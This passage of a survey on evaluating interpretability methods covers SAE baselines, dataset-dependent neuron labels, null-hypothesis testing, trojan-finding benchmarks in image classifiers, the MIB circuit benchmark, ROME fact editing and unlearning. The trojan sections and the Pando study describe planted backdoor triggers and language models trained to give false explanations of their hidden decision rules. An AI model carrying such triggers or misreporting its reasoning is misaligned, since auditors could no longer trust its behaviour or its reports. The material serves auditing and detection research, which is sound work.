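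Korznikov and colleagues are somewhat generous to the baselines in concluding that they match fully trained SAEs. The baseline that comes closest on detection is far behind on editing, and the one that scores highest on editing is weaker on detection. Across three layers in two language models, with three training runs each, the fully trained SAEs did significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on detection and editing.

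The soft-frozen baseline is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point r can be 0.8r + 0.6f, where f is any direction at right angles to r, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Its cosine with f is then 0.6, whereas two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional layer typically have a cosine of about ±0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within the permitted range is practically zero, but a partial match of 0.6 may well be enough for editing. When the directions could not move at all, the editing score fell to 0.55. However, tightening the limit to 0.95 still gave 0.68, even though it leaves room for a cosine of only about 0.31 with f, which counts against this explanation.

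The detection result is harder to dismiss. In a dictionary of 73,728 random directions, the best direction for each concept detected it nearly as well as the best learned feature did. With so many directions, some will align with almost any concept by chance, although the encoder could still learn when each one should be active. A good detection score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features.

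One experiment by Korznikov and colleagues does count against the SAEs themselves. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real language, four SAE designs each reproduced about 71% of the variation. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features. The fourth recovered 43%, compared with 99.9% when all features were equally common. Nearly all the features recovered in the uneven case were common ones. The artificial features occurred independently of one another, which real ones do not, but the result is still worrying because a safety researcher may be looking for a rare feature.

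### One neuron, three meanings

A label can also fail when only the text changes. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, collected the sentences that most activated each neuron in BERT, an early Google language model. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences described events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they were about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

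This was typical, as each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets. Pairs of annotators looked at either the ten sentences that most activated a neuron or ten random sentences, without knowing which. Both annotators found a pattern for 80% of the neurons, compared with 14% of the random sets. But they also both found patterns for 82% of random directions in activation space, so the result for neurons isn't good evidence of what they mean.

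As a rough analogy, the northernmost towns in Italy are German-speaking and the northernmost towns in Spain are Galician-speaking, but "north" doesn't mean either language. Neighbouring towns resemble each other, so the towns furthest in any direction in any country will seem to share a theme. BERT likewise places similar sentences close together, and each dataset occupies its own region of the space. Some of the patterns may also have come from the annotators, since the one who reported the most found nearly three times as many per direction as the one who reported the fewest.

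Bolukbasi and colleagues did find some directions with a stable meaning. They sorted sentences into five groups by how strongly they activated a neuron, then checked whether a word became steadily more or less common across the groups. About 2% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend in all four datasets, while chance would produce almost none. The ten sentences that most strongly activate a neuron are a poor way to find such directions.

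They recommended testing every interpretation on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) follows this advice by drawing its examples from a varied collection of text, but concedes that the illusion could still arise if a neuron is most active in only one kind of text. SAE features have the same weakness. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a feature for refusing requests that researchers had identified on chat conversations, but that failed to carry over when the same model read ordinary web text.

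### The dead salmon and the null hypothesis

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found parts of its brain that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested many small volumes of brain without correcting for the number of tests. Casper made the same complaint about research on circuits.

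Méloux and colleagues took the fish as a warning to their own field in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). They propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, which researchers should test against a null hypothesis: that the method would have done as well on a network without the learned computation. The researcher first chooses a measure of success, such as a probe's accuracy, and then applies the whole method to the real network and to B randomised copies. If k of the copies do at least as well as the real network, then

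p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

If none of 100 copies does as well, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. If seven do, p is 8/101, or about 0.08, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Twenty copies are enough to get below that threshold if none of them does as well.

They tried this on probes for three kinds of information. To detect whether film reviews were positive or negative, they trained probes on each layer of BERT and of 100 randomised versions of it. Probes on every layer of the real model did much better than guessing, but no layer's results were statistically distinguishable from those of the randomised versions. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers' results were distinguishable.

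In the last test, the probes had to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a small Pythia model. This time the random copies kept the trained embeddings. Those embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, which fell to 38% after the random layers. The trained layers improved slightly on the embeddings, and by the end of the network their lead over the random layers was far too large to be due to chance. Much of the model's information about location is therefore already in its embeddings, and the later layers add a little.

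In the film review test, even a random network receives the word "awful" as a consistent vector, and a probe can learn to associate that vector with bad reviews. A probe that beats guesswork therefore shows very little about what BERT computes. BERT's failure to beat the random copies also doesn't show that it ignores sentiment, because the experiment used only 1,000 sentences and averaged each one into a single vector, and BERT's advantage grew in the later layers.

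The choice of null hypothesis matters because each one tests something different. Randomising the whole network tests whether training made any difference. Randomising everything except the embeddings tests what the later layers add, and shuffling the labels tests whether the probe has only fitted noise. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to report which one they used. They exempt exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses, but not practical benchmarks. Without a null hypothesis, a benchmark can also give a good score to a method that has found nothing.

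### What passing can establish

An explanation that changes when the weights change may still be wrong. A program that turned a network's weights into a picture by an arbitrary formula would pass the parameter test, since new weights would give a different picture. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test of Adebayo and colleagues to a new image classifier and reports low similarity between the maps from before and after randomising the weights. It takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees", but the result supports only the weaker claim that the maps depend on the weights.

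Beating a null hypothesis also doesn't rule out rival explanations. Méloux and colleagues give a simple example. A network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A researcher who removes B finds that the network still works perfectly and reports that the circuit is A, while another who removes A reports that it is B. Both circuits reproduce the network's output on every input, so comparing outputs can't show which one is right.

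Interventions can distinguish between the candidate circuits. If someone sets X to 0 but forces A to 1, the real network outputs 1, whereas the circuit containing only B predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 instead rules out the circuit containing only A, which leaves the circuit with both units. Someone who preferred the simplest explanation would have rejected that circuit. In a large network with many overlapping routes from input to output, nobody knows in advance which interventions would distinguish the candidates.

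## Planted faults and other tests with a known answer

When researchers plant a fault in a network, they know the correct explanation for it, which they rarely know for an ordinary network's behavior. Suppose they take some training photographs that contain forks and relabel them as cicadas. The trained network will then often label a picture containing a fork as a cicada. To test an interpretability tool, the researchers can show its output to people who don't know about the fork and count how many identify it.

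A planted fault with a trigger resembles the faults developers worry about, because a test set reveals it only if it happens to contain the trigger. Since the researchers fix the list of faults in advance, they can't select only the neurons that gave the nicest pictures.

### Twelve trojans in an image classifier

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted twelve of these trojans in ResNet-50, a standard classifier that sorts photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For each trojan they altered between one in 1,500 and one in 3,000 training images, and then trained the network for two more passes over the data. Its accuracy on clean photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points. There were four trojans of each type:

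| Type | Trigger | Example | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small picture pasted into the photograph | A smiley emoji produces the answer "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style | The whole photograph redrawn in a certain texture | A piggy bank in the style of jellybeans becomes a ruler | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | An object that happens to be in the photograph | A fork produces the answer "cicada" | 31–43% |

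Half of the patch and style trojans worked on any photograph. The others needed a particular combination, such as a green star on a picture of a wallet.

Casper and colleagues first tried 16 attribution methods, the family that includes saliency maps. They gave the methods a large advantage by applying them to images that already contained a patch, which somebody looking for an unknown fault would not have. They then measured how well each map matched the patch's true location, using an edge detector as the baseline. Most methods struggled to beat the baseline, and only occlusion, which covers one region of the image at a time and records how the output changes, did so consistently. Five others, including the plain gradient, did modestly better than the edge detector on average. Occlusion may have done well partly because the patch was always one compact square, as it is known to struggle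 with features that are very small or very large.

Feature synthesis methods construct a picture that pushes the network towards the wrong answer, in the hope that it will look like the trigger. They do not need an image that contains the trigger. Casper and colleagues compared seven existing methods and two of their own by surveying ten groups of 100 people. Nine groups each saw pictures from a different method, and the tenth saw pictures from all nine. For each trojan, people chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

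No single method got people above 50% on average. The group that saw the results of all the methods did best, but not by a statistically significant margin. Nobody could reliably identify the style triggers with any method. Replacing the people with CLIP, a model that matches images to text, would have made the test much cheaper, but CLIP did worse than the people did.

The most relevant comparison for inner interpretability is between two ways of using feature visualisation. One visualises the output neuron for the wrong answer, such as "cicada". The other visualises each of the ten neurons in the previous layer that contribute most to that answer. The second method, which looks further inside the network, helped people less. Casper and colleagues think this is because several neurons together recognise the trigger, while many of the neurons that contribute to "cicada" have nothing to do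 with forks.

Most of the best methods came from research on fooling networks. They need the weights to compute gradients, but they do not explain any part of the network. SNAFUE, one of the team's own methods, is a partial exception. It generates patches that fool the classifier, then searches a large collection of real images for ones that produce similar activations in a late layer.

### Four secret triggers

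The team then opened the benchmark to others, and *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The previous record was 49%, and MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* page listed a $4,000 prize for beating it. Yun's team set a new record by improving one of the 2023 methods, which trains an image generator to produce patches that fool the classifier. Moore's team came second, Nicolson third, and Tagade and Rumbelow fourth.

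The classifier also contained four natural-feature trojans whose triggers the organisers kept secret. Entrants could use any method to find the triggers. Nguyen took part only in this half and used SNAFUE.

| Entry | Lawn mower (spoon) | Drum (carrot) | Coho salmon (chair) | Punching bag (potted plant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and others | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
| Nicolson | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
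| Moore and others | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| Nguyen | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

The column headings give the wrong answer each trojan produced, with the trigger in brackets. The organisers accepted "wooden spoon" and "flowerpot", so two entries found all four. This is much better than the survey scores would suggest, although the entrants were experts with full access to the network and the survey's participants were members of the public looking at ten pictures.

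Nicolson's method is close to what advocates of inner interpretability have in mind. It trains a linear map from CLIP's representation of a word to the classifier's activation space, which gives a direction for any named concept. It then measures how much the score for "drum" would rise if the activations moved a little in the "carrot" direction. A language model supplied the list of concepts to try. To remove concepts that any classifier would associate with drums, Nicolson also ran the analysis on a clean ImageNet model and kept the concepts for which the two models differed most.

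Yun's team also used a clean model. An engineer looking for a fault that arose in ordinary training will usually have no fault-free copy of the network, so the two perfect scores probably overstate how well these methods would work in practice.

### Recovering a whole rule

Casper's February 2023 challenge to mechanistic researchers was harder than finding a trojan, which is a single bad association, because they had to recover the entire rule behind a network's training labels. One network was a small image classifier trained to sort MNIST digits into two groups by a secret rule that could be stated in one sentence, and it agreed with the rule on about 96% of the test images. The other was a one-layer transformer that sorted pairs of whole numbers into two categories. Casper thought that an approach that failed on problems like these was unlikely to help much with the hard work in AI safety.

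Both challenges had answers within a few months of the announcement. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn worked on both at a hackathon, and they recovered the image classifier's rule in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*. Heimersheim later supported their account of the classifier's mechanism with interventions and causal scrubbing. Anyone can reproduce the analysis without a graphics processor.

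The transformer was less straightforward. In a follow-up post, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn explained how the transformer sorted the pairs but did not find the original rule. They argued that finding the rule would be intractable because the network had never learned it. Casper accepted this as a solution "with some reservations" in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* and announced more challenges. *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*, a later attempt by someone else, explained the same transformer fairly differently.

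The transformer shows a weakness in this kind of test. Researchers know the rule that produced the labels, but a network can compute something else that matches the rule on nearly every example. Trojans are less prone to this problem, because researchers can paste in the trigger and measure how often it causes the planted behavior.

The solutions count against the view that mechanistic researchers can only explain what they have already guessed. But the networks were tiny and the entrants analysed them by hand, two of Casper's original complaints. Casper also let entrants work out the rule by other means and then use it to find the mechanism, so a correct answer did not have to begin with the network's internals. Even very small networks can still be hard to explain. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that nobody has fully explained,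 and Bau Lab releases a new toy network to reverse-engineer most months in its *Mech Interp Puzzles*.

### A shared benchmark for language models

In 2025 Mueller and colleagues released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which comes closest to the common test that the critics asked for. It covers four language models, from GPT-2 small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The tasks include completing a sentence with the recipient's name, two-digit arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Part of the test data is private so that researchers cannot tune their methods to it. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the scoring and results of a competition based on MIB.

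The benchmark has two tracks. In the circuit track, a method has to find the part of the model that carries out a task. To score a circuit C, the evaluator replaces the activations outside it with ones from a counterfactual prompt, such as one where the names have changed places. Let m be the model's preference for the right answer over the counterfactual one, N the full model and ∅ an empty circuit, where everything has been replaced. Then

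faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Suppose the full model scores Mary 4 points above John, and the empty circuit scores John 4 points above Mary. A circuit that scores Mary 2 points above John has a faithfulness of (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75, and one that scores her 8 points above him has a faithfulness of 1.5. Faithfulness can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out parts of the model that push the output towards the wrong answer.

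MIB evaluates circuits at nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model, and reports two scores. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, so higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so lower is better. A circuit whose faithfulness exceeds 1 does better on CPR, because it is good at the task, but worse on CMD, because it doesn't behave like the model.

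Most of the leading methods are versions of attribution patching. Patching every connection in turn is slow, so these methods estimate the effect of changing an activation from a to a′ as (a′ − a) times the gradient at a. This fails when the gradient changes between a and a′. If the output is ReLU(a − 2), moving a from 1 to 4 raises the output from 0 to 2, but the gradient at 1 is zero, so the estimate is zero. Integrated gradients fix this by averaging the gradient over the path. Here the gradient is 0 for the first third of the path and 1 for the rest, which gives the correct estimate of 3 × ⅔ = 2.

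Researchers do not know the true circuits in the four language models. MIB therefore includes a model from InterpBench, a set of small transformers built to carry out a known computation. Comparing some of the baselines on both kinds of model is instructive:

| Method | Recovery of the known circuit (higher is better) | CMD for GPT-2 small on the names task (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
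| Attribution patching, average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Attribution patching, counterfactual activations | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| With integrated gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| With integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |

All of the methods beat random scores by a wide margin, which is progress, but they rank differently in the two columns. The method based on average activations is the second best at recovering the known circuit but by far the worst of the four on GPT-2 small. It may do badly there because the evaluation uses counterfactual activations. One small artificial model isn't enough to settle this, but the result is a reason to be careful about treating a good CMD as proof that a method has found the right circuit.

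Entries in the 2025 competition improved on these baselines. One team averaged the scores from several methods and had the best CPR in many of the comparisons it entered. Another team discarded connections whose estimated effect was positive on some samples of the data and negative on others, and did especially well on CMD. Arad and colleagues found no overall winner, because the best method depended on which score was used.

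That was still true in 2026. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compares two methods, JuntaLearner and MAttr, on twelve combinations of model and task. MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because of overshoot. The reported totals give an average CMD of about 0.24 for JuntaLearner and 0.92 for MAttr. A researcher could make either method look better by reporting only one of these scores, and a common benchmark was supposed to solve that problem. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that relevance patching (RelP), a version of attribution patching with a modified gradient, had the best CMD on three tasks with Llama 3.1 and the second best on the other two.

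### When the score prefers the wrong circuit

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested the scoring directly. They took circuits that were known by construction or already published, and swapped some parts for others while keeping the size the same. They then checked whether the circuit with the higher faithfulness score was also the one that more often matched the full model's answer on new prompts. They measured faithfulness by comparing the full range of output probabilities, which differs from MIB's formula, but two other measures also gave some worse circuits the higher score.

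The results depended heavily on what replaced the activations outside the circuit. In one InterpBench task, when zeros replaced them, an altered circuit outscored the known mechanism in 72% of comparisons, even though in those cases it agreed with the model 61 percentage points less often than the known mechanism did. When activations from another prompt replaced them, an altered circuit outscored the known mechanism in only 1% of comparisons, and the difference in agreement was less than a tenth of a percentage point. MIB uses activations from another prompt, so the larger failures seen with zeros don't apply to it.

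However, Geng and colleagues also looked at circuits that four automated methods had found in pretrained language models. Even when the replacement activations came from other prompts, selecting by faithfulness gave the worse circuit in 13–24% of pairs. Their explanation is that the parts inside a circuit receive unusual inputs once everything around them has changed, and this disrupts some circuits more than others. As evidence, they restored some of the original signals in 100 cases where the wrong choice had persisted, which reversed the choice in 96. Their own standard has a similar limitation, because they also measured agreement with the rest of the model replaced. It shows which circuit reproduces the model's answers under one kind of replacement, which need not be the circuit the model uses.

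### Finding a variable inside a model

In MIB's other track, a method has to find where a model represents a variable, such as the carried 1 in an addition. The test is to copy the variable's value from one run of the model into another. For example, 17 + 25 involves carrying a 1 into the tens column, but 12 + 13 doesn't. If the method has found the carry, copying it from the first sum into the second should make the model answer 35 instead of 25. The score is the percentage of cases in which copying the value has the predicted effect.

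The best baseline was usually distributed alignment search, which trains a set of directions until swapping them has the right effect. For the carry in Llama 3.1, it scored 54%, averaged over layers, compared with 35% for swapping the entire activation vector. In Gemma 2 2B, the scores were only 31% and 29%. SAE features generally did no better than a selection of ordinary neurons.

In the competition, one team raised the score for finding a city's country in Llama 3.1 from 58% to 70% by adding non-linear steps to the search. Arad and colleagues are cautious about this gain, because a flexible enough method can find variables that the model does not contain. The same problem arises when probes succeed on random networks. The simpler of the team's two versions did about as well as the more flexible one, which is somewhat reassuring, but a test on a network known to lack the variable would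 be better evidence.

Only four teams took part in the two tracks. Orgad and colleagues credit MIB with making it possible to compare methods that nobody could compare before, but point out that such studies concentrate on predicting a single token, while people use language models to write long answers. MIB's circuit track also tests only whether methods can find where a circuit is. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) builds on InterpBench to test whether AI agents can explain what the parts of a circuit do, a step that still depends mostly on people.

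### Are planted faults too easy, or just different?

Casper and colleagues raised an objection to their own benchmark. Networks tend to learn trojans as unusually strong associations, so trojans may be much easier to find than faults that arise in ordinary training. They replied that, although finding an easy fault proves little, trojans are a basic sanity check because a tool that cannot find an easy fault is unlikely to find a hard one.

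In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) make the same argument for language models, where researchers have also planted hidden objectives. They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten pieces of information. Each copy followed a secret rule that used one to four of these. Some copies were trained to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation, and the rest were not trained to explain themselves. A language model then saw ten of a copy's decisions, usually with the output of one interpretability tool, and had to predict that copy's other decisions.

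When the model's explanations were truthful, asking it for its reasons worked at least as well as any tool. When they were false or missing, gradient-based methods improved accuracy by 3–5 percentage points, and RelP did best, as it had on several MIB tasks. SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that gradients reflected which pieces of information affected the decision, while the other tools mostly reflected what the information was. They conclude that methods that struggle in such a simple setting are unlikely to succeed in a real audit.

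This is a good reply if planted faults are easier in every respect, but some may be harder in ways that don't matter for real faults. The SAEs used in *Pando* came from earlier work on Gemma, so their dictionaries may have lacked an item for a rule that training added later. Tagade and Rumbelow had a related problem in the 2024 competition. Their method generates a typical example of a class, and the class's ordinary features tended to crowd out the trojan. A network should mostly associate salmon with fish, so a tool that doesn't mention the chair may still be accurate. Nguyen's guess of boxing gloves for the punching bag looks like the same kind of mistake.

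The best way to answer the objection is to try the same tools on faults nobody planted. Casper and colleagues did this with SNAFUE on a smaller classifier. Without a person guiding the search, it found successful versions of all nine known attacks in which pasting one natural image into another fools an ImageNet classifier. It also found new weaknesses, some of which seemed to reflect biases in the training data. For example, adding a young child to a picture of a tandem bicycle could make the classifier call it a tricycle. SNAFUE was much less successful when the two classes had little in common. In a test of whether clothing could be mistaken for traffic-related objects, which might matter for a self-driving car, only one of 1,000 natural patches worked on at least half of the images.

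SNAFUE can find faults that arose in ordinary training, but in the competition it identified only one of the four secret triggers. Finding ordinary faults and finding planted triggers seem to be different abilities, though four triggers and one entrant are too few to show how closely they are related.

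## Finding where a fact is stored and trying to edit it there

Casper considered edits guided by an explanation to be among the strongest evidence for it. Meng, Bau and colleagues seemed to provide such evidence in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They traced facts to particular layers of a language model and rewrote them there. The edits worked, but a year later other researchers found that editing worked almost as well in layers where the tracing had not found the fact.

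### Causal tracing on one sentence

Given the words "The Space Needle is in downtown", a language model should continue with "Seattle". Causal tracing looks for the internal states that carry the information it needs to do so. The researcher runs the model in three ways:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the sentence normally, and the researcher records its activations at every token and layer.
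2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the input vectors for "The Space Needle". The model can no longer tell what the sentence is about, so "Seattle" becomes unlikely.
3. In the restoration run, the noise stays, but the researcher puts back one recorded state, at one token and one layer, and lets the model compute the rest. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that state carried information the model uses to answer.

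Repeating the third run for every token and layer maps where the information is. In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), the noise cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring one state raised the probability to 0.3, the restoration would recover (0.3 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001), or about 32% of the loss.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring a single layer-15 state at the subject's last token (the "le" of "Needle" in this example) recovered 8.7 of them. States in the final layers at the end of the sentence also mattered, as expected, because the model is about to answer there. At the subject's last token, restoring the contributions of MLP blocks recovered up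 to 6.6 points, and restoring those of attention only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers look up facts about the subject as the model finishes reading its name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the sentence.

### How ROME rewrites a fact

To test this idea, they built an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the second weight matrix of an MLP block, W, as a memory. A vector k that represents the subject acts as a key, and the product Wk is the value that the block looks up. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME needs a key k\* for the Space Needle and a new value v\*. It gets the key by averaging the block's activations at the subject's last token over 50 short random contexts. It finds the value by searching for an output that makes the model answer "Paris" without changing how the model continues "The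 Space Needle is a". It then changes W so that the output for any key k becomes

W′k = Wk + (v\* − Wk\*) · (u·k) / (u·k\*), where u = C⁻¹k\*

For k = k\* the fraction is 1, so the output is exactly v\*. The output for every other key shifts by part of the same change, depending on how much the key overlaps with u. The matrix C, which summarises the keys that occur in Wikipedia text, reduces interference with other memories. If C had no effect and all keys had length 1, a key at right angles to k\* would keep its old value, while a key with a cosine similarity of 0.8 would get 80% of the change. Editing the Space Needle's location can therefore also change the locations the model gives for similar landmarks.

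Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset they made of false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". These are the results for GPT-2 XL:

| Method | Prefers the new answer | Also when reworded | Still right about similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22% | 25% | 78% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 88% | 40% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99% | 49% | 70% |
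| ROME | 100% | 96% | 75% |

After the ROME edit, the model wrote that Curie had invented the first vaccine, but it did not describe the physicist Robert Millikan as a doctor, as models edited with some rival methods did. Fifteen volunteers judged ROME's text more consistent with the new fact than text from the limited fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent.

On average across many facts, the edits generalised best when made in the middle layers at the subject's last token, where tracing had also found the large effects. Meng and colleagues took this agreement as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

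### Fact by fact, the agreement disappears

Hase and colleagues checked whether the agreement held for individual facts. They tested 652 facts from CounterFact that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, already completed correctly. ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J by default, a choice based on averaged tracing results. But tracing placed many of these facts in other layers, such as 1–3 or 16–20. If tracing shows where to edit, ROME should do worse on those facts.

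Edits did not work better where the tracing effect was larger. At layer 6, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, so edits did very slightly better where the tracing effect was smaller. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also found that, across nine layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

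The 94.7% is less informative than it looks because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer except the last. Most of the variation was therefore probably between the last layer and the rest, which left little for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues ran a better test by trying four editing methods on five versions of the task, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. The layer then explained an average of 58.5% of the variation. Much more was left unexplained, but the tracing results never accounted for more than an additional 3.2 percentage points. Tracing did relatively well when the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise in the subject, because this task closely copies the tracing procedure. Even then, ignoring the tracing results and always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better.

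The edits can succeed anyway because each layer adds its result to the residual stream, so a large enough change in one layer can outweigh the others. Suppose four layers add 1, 3, 3 and 1 to the model's preference for Seattle over Paris. Changing the last contribution from 1 to −10 reduces the total from 8 to −3, and the model answers "Paris", even though that layer contributed little to the original answer. ROME searches the layer the researcher chooses for a value that produces the new answer, and it can often find one. In a real model, the change also affects what later layers add. Hase and colleagues left this explanation as a hypothesis: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

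Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well, which makes the result less surprising for those layers. Interpretability also informed other parts of ROME besides the choice of layer. ROME's design relies on the view of MLP blocks as memories, and Hase and colleagues acknowledge that tracing drew attention to the subject's last token, where edits work better on average. Orgad and colleagues list this family of methods among the well-validated practical uses of interpretability.

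### Was the explanation wrong, or only unhelpful?

Hase and colleagues think tracing and editing require different information. Tracing shows which activations carry a fact while the model processes a sentence. Editing the fact requires knowing which weights to change, and the best ones may be in a different layer. Tracing could therefore be entirely correct and still not help in choosing a layer to edit.

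On a stricter reading, closer to Casper's standard, an explanation that cannot guide action has not been shown to be right. ROME also succeeds at layers where tracing finds little, so its success no longer gives much independent support to the claim, based on tracing, that a particular layer stores a particular fact. The same problem affects other research that uses editing to confirm a location. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* describes a case in which the best possible edit at a location seems to give strong evidence for that location, although the localisation clearly fails.

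These readings are compatible. The first explains how tracing could be right, and the second is that tracing needs other evidence. Some later evidence is unfavourable. When *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, three different wordings led to layers 12, 16 and 20. If the model stores this fact in one place, tracing did not find it reliably. Or a single layer may be the wrong unit, as Sharkey and colleagues suggest when discussing edits to individual layers.

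Results also differ between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that generate text by filling in masked words. Tracing results and editing success correlated at 0.98 across the layers of LLaDA, but at only 0.33 in Dream, because edits to Dream worked well over a much wider range of layers. Like Meng and colleagues, the paper compared layers, so even the correlation of 0.98 does not show that tracing can be used to choose a layer for an individual fact.

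### What became of editing

Meng and colleagues intended ROME as a tool for studying memory, and said it was not a practical way to train models. It edits one fact at a time, and in only one direction. After an edit to "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle", the model may still name the Space Needle when asked for Seattle's iconic landmark, so changing both directions takes two edits. *But is it really in Rome?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found many more limitations and warned that readers could infer too much from the original results.

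A model edited to say that the Space Needle is in Paris may still say that it is in the United States, because the edit targets one answer and nothing makes the model revise what follows from it. Removing knowledge, which researchers call unlearning, has a similar problem. *FaithUn* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "superficial unlearning" for methods that leave connected knowledge in place or erase unrelated knowledge. Many facts also have several parts and do not fit into a one-sentence edit, a limitation *Believe It or Not* (2025) had to address when implanting more complex facts.

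Repeated edits can damage the whole model. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) cites two 2024 papers by Gupta and colleagues, one on how large numbers of edits cause gradual and catastrophic forgetting, and the other on how to prevent a sequence of ROME edits from making a model collapse. Later methods try to limit the damage. AlphaEdit (2025), a descendant of ROME, restricts each change to directions that should leave a chosen set of other facts unchanged. In 2026, Orgad and colleagues still described surgical fixes to models as "not yet fully practical".

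### Does the right location help with unlearning?

The weak results might only mean that researchers had located the facts badly. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* by trying to make models forget a tenth of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. They first tried three existing ways of choosing which tenth of the MLP value vectors (what each neuron in an MLP block adds to the residual stream when active) to change. In both models, choosing the vectors at random balanced forgetting and remembering better than any of the three.

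They then set up a test in which they knew where the facts were stored. They trained a model on the facts to be kept, then taught it the remaining facts by changing only a randomly selected tenth of the value vectors. To remove those facts, they changed either the same vectors or a different random tenth. Across four unlearning methods, two models and two measures of success, changing the true location was never significantly better (the lowest p-value was 0.31). With only five runs per condition, the experiment could have missed a small advantage, but the differences were slight and sometimes favoured the wrong location.

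This supports Hase and colleagues' view that a location can be correct and still not help anyone choose what to change. However, Lee and colleagues measured only how well the model forgot and what else it lost. They didn't check whether someone could recover the forgotten facts, which a model may still contain after it stops giving them as answers.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) checked whether unlearning methods change the weights that store the facts being removed. They taught two language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, the personal details of invented people. Training on each group of people could change only that group's own randomly scattered 5% of the trainable weights, so the right weights were known. They scored each method on how well it targeted those weights, with 0.5 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect. AlphaEdit and MemFlex,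 which both try to target relevant parts of the model, scored 0.50. SimNPO, which can change any weight, scored about 0.515. An "oracle" method that received the true locations scored about 0.91.

After AlphaEdit, the smaller model still reproduced 63% of the tokens in the email addresses it should have forgotten, compared with 37% after MemFlex, 18% after SimNPO and 2% after the oracle method. Boglioni and colleagues then trained the models briefly on other people's details and asked them for the forgotten details up to 200 times. The models leaked the fewest email addresses after the oracle method. The oracle method and SimNPO protected phone and driver's licence numbers equally well. But SimNPO lowered the larger model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 25–31 percentage points, while the oracle method lowered it by at most 1.5.

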